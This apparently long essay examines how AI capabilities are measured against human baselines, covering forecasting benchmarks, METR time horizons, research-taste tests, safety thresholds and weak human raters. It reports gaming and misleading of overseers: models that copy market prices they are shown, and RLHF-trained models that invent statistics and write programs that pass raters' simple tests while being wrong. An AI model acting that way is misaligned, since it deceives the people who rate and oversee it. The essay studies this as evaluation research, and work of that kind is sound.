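The people and the AI systems also answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts their scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's squared error from the forecaster's. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) introduced an updated version of the benchmark, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed analysis by a pseudonymous writer, shows how the current adjustment works. On the 57 market questions from the human round that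 had resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 on a different set of questions. The benchmark therefore compares how far each side beat the market. If market prices have become more accurate since 2024, a given margin is now harder to achieve, and the frozen baseline would be unfair to the models rather than the people.

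The published scores are easy to misread for another reason. ForecastBench converts the adjusted score $s$ to a percentage,

$$\text{Brier Index}=100\left(1-\sqrt{s+C}\right)$$

where $C$ is the market's average squared error on all the resolved market questions. Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. Newer questions had been harder for the market, which raised $C$ by more than a third. A reader who compared an AI system's August score with the human score from April would have seen a gap that wasn't there.

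Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them in teams, which research has found to be more accurate. It says that about eight people answered each question, under heavy time pressure, and that even a basic job for a client would involve at least 16. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post made the opposite objection, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the model. This applies less to Cassi, whose system is itself a kind of crowd. Good Judgment is right that the benchmark doesn't measure the best that people can do, but its objection doesn't show how much better a team would have scored.

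It also doubts whether the questions are suitable. Two of the institute's examples of market questions were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. These questions suit a system that can quickly look up a lot of data, and they are not much like the ones Good Judgment's clients ask, which concern unfamiliar situations with little data. ForecastBench also uses only yes-or-no questions, and those that have resolved tend to cover short time spans.

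Some superforecasters also had doubts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who noted that, with enough entries, one would eventually beat the human score by chance.

The institute announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. A new round would remove the two-year gap, but Good Judgment argues that the gap would start growing again unless the institute also lets people work in teams and update their forecasts.

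### Copying the market

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and the institute that runs it found that some models repeat that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. Since prices are fairly accurate, copying them produces a decent score. But a price summarises what the people trading in the market believe, so a model that copies it is still relying on human judgment, even though its forecasts are scored against what actually happens.

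Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the displayed price unchanged in August 2026 would have had a Brier Index of about 70.9 on market questions. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than copying the price would have.

In a stricter test of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did clearly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the price from ten days later, when forecasts were due, which was somewhat more accurate. Only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came close to convincingly beating the market. Dominus did not correct those two p-values for multiple tests, arguing that other people had singled out both entries before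 the analysis.

Dominus compared the forecasts of the institute's own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price in the prompt. Without the price, their median index was 51.5, barely above the 50 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. With it, the median was 68.1, still below the score for copying the price. Most of the models' apparent forecasting ability therefore came from the prompt, and their own changes to the price made their scores worse.

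Copying can't explain all of Cassi's result, since copying even the newer price would have scored only 72.3. Some other high-ranking entries look more suspicious. In one, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. Dominus says this doesn't prove copying, because an independent forecaster may reach the same view as the market. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

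*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a company preprint from June 2026, reached a similar conclusion about general-purpose models. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds, the models added almost no information to the market price, and the amount did not increase with scale. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but that figure comes from the one released round, so it has the same weakness as the benchmark's baseline.

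Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its written explanations, the system relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The bank did cut rates, which gave the superforecasters a small advantage on the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064, compared with their 0. If the bank had not cut rates, that forecast would have scored 0.85, compared with their 1.

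Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) offers more recent evidence that people can still beat a market. Superforecasters' election-eve forecasts for 16 races had an average Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket. Both scores are calculated as if the Democrat had won in Alaska, where the race was undecided. But the races weren't independent. The superforecasters were more confident than the market in several Democrats who won, so a single correct view of the national mood could account for much of the lead.

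### A live comparison

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids several of these problems by collecting new human forecasts each season. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, get three days for each question. They can see each other's forecasts and discuss them. AI forecasting systems, or bots, answer the same questions, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from them so that they can't copy. It picks the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, then compares the bot team's combined forecast with the professionals'. If a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the score is

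$$100\times\ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

where each $p$ is the team's probability for yes. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

The summer results come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
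| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1, from the p-value |

A score of −20 is like the bots giving 41% to an event that happened when the professionals gave it 50%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 49.9%. The professionals' lead in the summer had a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time by chance. The interval is still consistent with a moderate lead for either side. The change since 2025 is much clearer than the change between spring and summer 2026, which could easily be due to chance.

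Good Judgment said in its July reply that professionals had led in all of Metaculus's competitions "by a large margin". In Metaculus's spring analysis, published in September, most of that margin was gone. The professionals' individual rankings are a better argument for them. They took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer, though that was down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

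According to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions in the spring, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots scored 3.5 points above the professionals on questions that asked for a number and 2.5 points below them on yes-or-no questions, though the samples were small.

The choice of bots matters as much as the choice of people. When Wilson combined all 274 summer bots instead of the best ten, the combined score fell from −0.26 to −12.08, which put them about as far behind the professionals as the best bots had been in 2024.

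Ranks in open contests can be even more misleading. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, reports that a bot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, in the top 7%. But most entrants had answered only some of the questions, and the bot also ranked 37th among the 51 who forecast on more than three quarters of them, which put it in the bottom half. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 2026 bots held five of the top ten places in that season's cup. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close.

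### What events can settle

The Brier score will still measure accuracy if bots become far better than every professional forecaster, because it compares each forecast with whether the event happened. A forecaster whose score falls from 0.10 to 0.08 on the same questions has improved, even if nobody can follow its reasoning.

Losing the human reference would still matter, because a better human score proves that a model can improve. Once models outperform people, only a better model can prove this. Nobody knows the lowest Brier score possible on a set of real questions, because some events are partly a matter of chance. In the earlier example, 0.16 is the best anyone can do if each event really has an 80% or 20% chance and nothing more can be known in advance. The same score could also mean that the forecaster missed something that could have been known.

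People also remain involved in deciding what counts as an outcome. Metaculus had to annul 30 of its 327 questions in the spring.

Many of the questions decision-makers care about most are conditional, such as how likely a recession is if a law passes. If the law doesn't pass, the forecast can't be scored. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute was working on a new test.

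Even a conditional forecast that resolves may not answer the causal question that prompted it. Alexander's example is whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. Voters might elect them because the economy is already bad, in which case the right answer is yes even if their policies are harmless. Events can't settle whether their victory would cause a downturn, because we see what happens after only one of the two possible results. An AI forecaster could try to account for other causes by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, but Alexander knows of no studies showing how well this works.

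The institute's answer is to use Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it out many times, so they can see the full range of outcomes with and without the change. This could measure how much worse an AI system is at causal questions than at ordinary ones within the game. Applying the result to real policy requires assuming that the drop would be about the same size outside the game, which is hard to check because researchers can't replay real events.

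Distant questions resolve too late to be of much use, because a model that makes a ten-year forecast will be long obsolete by the time the forecast resolves. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Three years later, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score them on only 38 near-term questions. The two groups did about equally well, so their scores are little help in deciding which group to believe about the end of the century.

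Forecasts of rare events are even harder to evaluate. Suppose a type of disaster has a 1% chance of happening in each case, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 2%. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.0001. An evaluator would need about 1,600 resolved questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error, and there will never be that many for the worst disasters.

A forecaster's accuracy in one field doesn't guarantee accuracy in another. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts in which crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A good general record may be a poor guide to accuracy about AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated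 this progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance to AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, within the year. One surprise at 5% proves little, but a long run of errors in the same direction is a sign of poor calibration. Forecasters could discover that bias because the questions resolved. When questions never resolve, evaluators can check only whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other.

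## Task difficulty measured in human time and expert skill

Evaluators also use people to measure how hard a task is. If skilled programmers need five minutes for one task and five hours for another, a model that can do the longer one is probably more capable. METR, a research non-profit, used this idea to build a widely followed chart of AI progress. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it.

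Higher scores are better on this measure, and in principle it has no upper limit, since there is always a longer task. In practice, it requires people who can finish the longer tasks and the money to pay them.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure task difficulty by human completion time. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks that a program can score. It uses the geometric mean duration of their successful attempts as the task's human time. The model tries each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the professionals. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and finds the human time at which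 that chance is 50%.

The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose $h$ is 4 hours and $\beta$ is 1, a slope chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. The model should then succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the same relation the other way round, as the horizon for any success rate $p$:

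$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the example, the 80% horizon is one hour. With a slope of 0.5, it would be 15 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be four hours.

The hours in a model's horizon describe how hard a task is, though people often take them for the time the model can work on its own. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

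METR also times people who start each task with little background, much like new hires. Someone who already knew the code would be faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### Errors in the human times

METR's curve treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the curve's shape from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new curve predicted held-out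 results better than METR's did. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

METR typically has about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate instead. It also leaves failed attempts out of the average. Suppose four experts try a task, two finish in 4 and 9 hours, and the other two give up after 20. The geometric mean of 4 and 9 is 6, so METR would count it as a six-hour task, even though half the experts couldn't do it in 20 hours.

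*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that counting failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks alike multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. The trend would be wrong if METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

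### Running out of long tasks

To locate the 50% point, evaluators need plenty of tasks that the model fails. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, warned that measuring very long horizons would require difficult tasks with long human attempts, which could be impractical to collect.

In February 2026, METR's test had too few long tasks to measure the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the test had only 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR's David Rein called the measurement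 "extremely noisy" in a comment quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI.

The upper limit is so high because it rests on extrapolation. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks and the test contains nothing longer. By the formula above, its horizon is 16 hours if the slope is 2, 32 hours if it is 1, and 128 hours if it is 0.5. Results on shorter tasks help to estimate the slope, but only if the curve keeps its shape beyond eight hours, and Nguyen and Fithian found that the shape changes even among the tasks METR has. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

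Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each and having two people do each one would take 3,200 hours of expert work. Four attempts per task would take 6,400 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work, and failed attempts cost money without adding to the average. The new tasks would also soon be too short. If the longest ones were four times the best model's horizon and horizons doubled every four months, the best model's horizon would match them in eight months, some of which the evaluators would have spent timing people.

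Some tasks, such as unsolved problems in mathematics, have no measured human time because nobody has finished them. An expert could guess how long a solution would take, but nobody could check the guess until someone solved the problem. Unsolved problems can still be good tests, but solving one doesn't establish a model's time horizon.

Cotra, who works at METR, also doubts that human time means much for very long tasks. Several people can work on parts of a month-long software project at the same time, which is hard to do when debugging one failing test. Cotra compares long projects to a school test with 100 questions, which amounts to 100 tasks of 30 seconds each. METR excludes tasks that split this easily, but most work that takes months can be at least partly divided. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete much larger projects by handing out pieces to copies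 of itself. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. A project that takes one person six months and a team two weeks would count as a two-week task.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old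 ones, so the longest time horizons probably depend more on estimates than on timed attempts.

The update also included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People again served as raters for these tasks, because no program can decide whether an evaluation is worth running.

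Time horizons on clean, automatically scored tasks may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At the current rate of doubling, a factor of 33 would amount to a delay of about a year and a half, but Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one. METR had cautioned that horizons would differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

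### TasteVal: more efficient than the experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measures one kind of judgment, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The tested model proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries them out and reports the results. This keeps the tested model's programming ability from affecting its score. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

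The comparison group was 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and limits but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best attempt on each task became the human baseline.

Because two runs rarely end with the same score, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score $s$ of the weaker one:

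$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{computing time the expert needed to reach }s}{\text{computing time the model needed to reach }s}$$

If the expert used all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Multipliers on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. The average is a geometric mean, so a model with a multiplier of 20 on one task and 0.2 on another would average 2.

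The formula has the same weakness as the ARC-AGI-3 score, because nothing a model does after passing the expert's best score counts. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid this by comparing the newest models with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, and then converting the result into human units. If Opus 5.0 were 1.1 times as efficient as the experts and a newer model were twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, the newer model would get 2.2. Differences between the newest models' scores therefore come from comparisons with Opus 5.0 rather than with the experts.

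Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. At the recent pace, the human comparison mainly shows roughly when models passed the experts. If the experts had been twice as efficient, models would have passed them about three months later. The interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier runs from slightly better than the experts to more than four times as good, a range equal to almost six months of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier, but the trend is uncertain too, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the doubling time. If the trend continued for a year, a multiplier of 2.3 would become about 12 at the slow end of that interval and 300 at the fast end.

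A compute multiplier of 300 also wouldn't mean results 300 times as good. Jaffe and Sherburn separately measured how much a model's final score exceeded that of a deliberately weak solution, and divided this by the experts' lead over the same solution. That ratio has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Over a year it would grow by a factor of 1.8, while the compute multiplier grew by a factor of 16. Both measures compare the same runs with the same experts. The compute multiplier is useful for estimating how much faster research could go with a given number of chips, while the final score is a better guide to whether models find things that people don't.

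The evidence so far on whether models can invent something new is weak. None of the 540 solutions that models submitted contained a component new to the literature. But none of the experts' solutions did either, so this may only show that 40 hours on one chip is too little for real invention. The best experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored smaller gains, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

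The tasks were also tidier than most research, because the model could always check its score on a validation set. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the scores, so a comparison with experts who also lacked them would have been more favorable to the model. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant.

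### Thresholds defined by a human job

These measures matter for safety because developers often justify releasing a model by arguing that it isn't capable of something dangerous. They need an upper bound on its abilities to argue this, which they can get from a test that the model fails. If a model can't do the work of an AI researcher, the developer has less need to ask whether it would sabotage that work. Once it can, the developer has to show that the model is aligned, which is much harder to test.

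Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold of this kind, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Its tests showed that earlier models fell short. Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model met the threshold. They said it did not, and Anthropic relied on their answer.

The researchers knew the job and had used the model, and no benchmark can replace that experience. But there were few of them, and they worked for the company whose release depended on their answer. Even if 16 people picked at random all said no, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree.

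Even people who follow AI closely can underestimate its progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March Cotra thought this prediction was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. The time horizon reported in November, a working week, falls between the two guesses.

A job is also an awkward threshold for current models because their abilities are so uneven. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 used computing time more efficiently than the experts, but in METR's tests no model could design a useful evaluation. Such a model might never fully replace an entry-level researcher but could still greatly speed up other researchers' work.

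### Measuring the speed-up instead

Anthropic's policy now uses a threshold based on a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5, its published report on the model's abilities and risks. About six weeks later, METR concluded from an outside investigation that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

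This measure compares the company's pace with its own earlier pace, so it doesn't depend on a judgment about what a typical researcher can do. But evaluators have to work out how much of the increase came from AI rather than from other causes, such as more chips or staff.

A randomised trial could answer part of that question. Developers get a list of tasks and may use AI only on a randomly chosen subset. METR ran a trial like this in 2025 and found no significant gain in productivity. These trials measure the effect of AI on actual work, and they still work when the model is better than people. But they take months, and newer models have usually come out by the time they finish.

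Comparisons of time per task have also become harder to interpret because developers now run several AI agents at once, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains. Suppose a developer sets three agents to work on three tasks, each of which would have taken six hours by hand, and all three finish after six hours. Comparing the time per task shows no benefit, although the developer has done three tasks in the time usually needed for one. Counting finished tasks per week would solve that problem but requires a longer trial. METR has also tried using transcripts of agents' work to estimate the time saved, which is quicker but needs someone, or another model, to judge how long the work would have taken a person.

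Outside auditors can look at evidence that no benchmark contains. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided internal data on training and computing power, test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz, the unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, which someone who looked only at public models could still argue.

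Readers of the audit can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that was missing. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation even for researchers with full access, and those at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An audit like this also depends on the company agreeing to give auditors access.

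## Judges who are weaker than the system they judge

Evaluators can check forecasts against what happened and use programs to score some software tasks. But a person has to read and judge much of what models produce, and that person can mark down only the faults they notice. Noticing faults takes time as well as skill. Huyen points out that a garbled book summary is obviously bad, but you may have to read the book to check a coherent one.

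Suppose a rater grades answers that make ten claims each. The rater can check the six easiest claims and accepts any of the other four that sound confident. If models get the easier claims right first, the rating is

$$\text{rating}=\min(q,6)+s$$

where $q$ is the number of true claims and $s$ is the number of uncheckable claims that the rater accepts.

| | True claims | Checked and found true | Accepted unchecked | Rating |
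|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Model C | 9 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Model D | 6 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The rating works well for telling model A from model B. But model C gets the same rating as B despite being much more accurate, and model D gets full marks because it sounds more confident, though it is no more accurate than B. A good reputation could raise D's rating as much as a confident tone does. Once a model gets the six easy claims right, its developer can raise the rating only by making the other claims more convincing.

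### More convincing without being more correct

Developers train models on ratings that have this weakness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs the second scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who rate the outputs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

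The readers judged two models, one trained on ratings of answers to the same kind of question and the other on general chatbot preferences.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
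| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training than before. In the top row, raters choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time. The trained models invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first.

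The programming result resembles the example with the ten claims. Raters tended to check programs with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. When they rewarded correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward, not the training method. The models were small by today's standards, and raters with more time would have caught more errors. But the raters hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

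Raters showed no sign of benefiting from a model's explanation in *Justified or Just Convincing* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), even though an explanation gives them something to check. In the study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. With about 150 verdicts in each condition, a drop that small could be chance.

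To measure this on a larger scale, Zhu and colleagues sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater who sees no explanation judges it correctly. They then calculate the share of correct verdicts with the explanation, $v$, in each group, and take the average:

$$v_{\text{bal}}=\frac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{right, easy}}+v_{\text{right, hard}}+v_{\text{wrong, easy}}+v_{\text{wrong, hard}}\right)$$

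An answer is "hard" here if the rater misjudged it without the explanation. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is 90% accurate. That rater scores 1 on both groups of right answers but 0 on both groups of wrong ones, so their $v_{\text{bal}}$ is 0.5.

The study compared seven models on five benchmarks, using language models as raters. The most accurate models tended to have the lowest $v_{\text{bal}}$, mostly because of how raters judged their wrong answers. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are on harder questions. But training on preferences also seemed to make wrong answers harder to catch, even within a single model. For one small model on grade-school mathematics, raters used the explanation to catch 72% of the hard wrong answers before the training and 60% after. Raters did better when given outside information, such as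 a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem, but not when the explanations were reworded.

### Rating the reputation

Raters also bring expectations. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. A web page first introduced the model, but for two thirds of the participants it described a stronger or weaker model than the one they would use. All participants then worked with their assigned model on an image, a job-application message and some humorous acronyms.

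Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one than they were getting rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after they used the model but didn't close. The quality of their work depended on which model they used, not on how it was described, but it didn't predict how their impressions of the model changed. Those impressions improved when the model met their expectations and when they felt more confident working with it.

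The link between expectations and opinion is partly built in, because people who say a model exceeded their expectations have almost said that their opinion of it rose. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, so a flaw in its scoring could have hidden a real link between opinion and performance. Morabito and colleagues apply their conclusion to the preference data behind public leaderboards. That seems less certain, because their participants rated one named model as a whole, and a test that hides the model's name removes much of the effect they found.

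### When doctors can no longer improve the answer

Asking experts to edit a model's answers tests whether they still see its faults, because an expert who misses a fault can't correct it. OpenAI did this with HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic medical conversations that it built in 2025 with 262 doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 grades the replies against a total of 48,000 medical criteria. OpenAI also had doctors write replies, either from scratch or by editing a model's reply.

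In a test with AI models from September 2024, doctors could improve the models' replies, and doctors who worked without AI scored lowest. With models from April 2025, the doctors' responses were no longer significantly better than the AI's, according to DHInsights.

The scores don't show whether the doctors were unable to see the remaining faults or fixed faults that the criteria didn't cover. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the format may favour the models. The grader, GPT-4.1, was also one of the models that outscored the doctors, and language models tend to favour their own answers. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate. Detailed criteria leave less room for this bias than a general question about which reply is better, and GPT-4.1's grades matched doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades matched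 each other.

Models can outscore doctors on criteria that doctors helped write, partly because checking whether a reply mentions a drug interaction is easier than remembering to mention it. The criteria also draw on the knowledge of many doctors, while each human reply came from only one. A model's score can therefore rise well above any single doctor's, but it won't reflect anything that none of the doctors thought to include in the criteria.

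On HealthBench Professional, a harder version of HealthBench, doctors had unlimited time and internet access. They scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same as the doctors, at 43.8, and Grok 4.2 scored lower, at 36.1.

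### Non-experts checked against experts

Scalable oversight aims to strengthen raters who are too weak to judge a system. An evaluator can test a scalable oversight method by using it on questions whose answers are already known.

The basic test is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a set-up in which a non-expert who can't do the task uses the method under test to supervise a model that can. An expert who can reliably judge the output sets the standard. The method succeeds to the extent that the non-expert's supervision gives results as good as the expert's.

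An early sandwiching experiment, published in 2022, found that people who could question a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them.

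That strategy can beat the chatbot without anyone evaluating anything. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and a person knows the answers to 30%, spread evenly over the questions that the model gets right and wrong. The person answers those and copies the model on the rest, so together they get

$$0.3+0.7\times0.7=79\%$$

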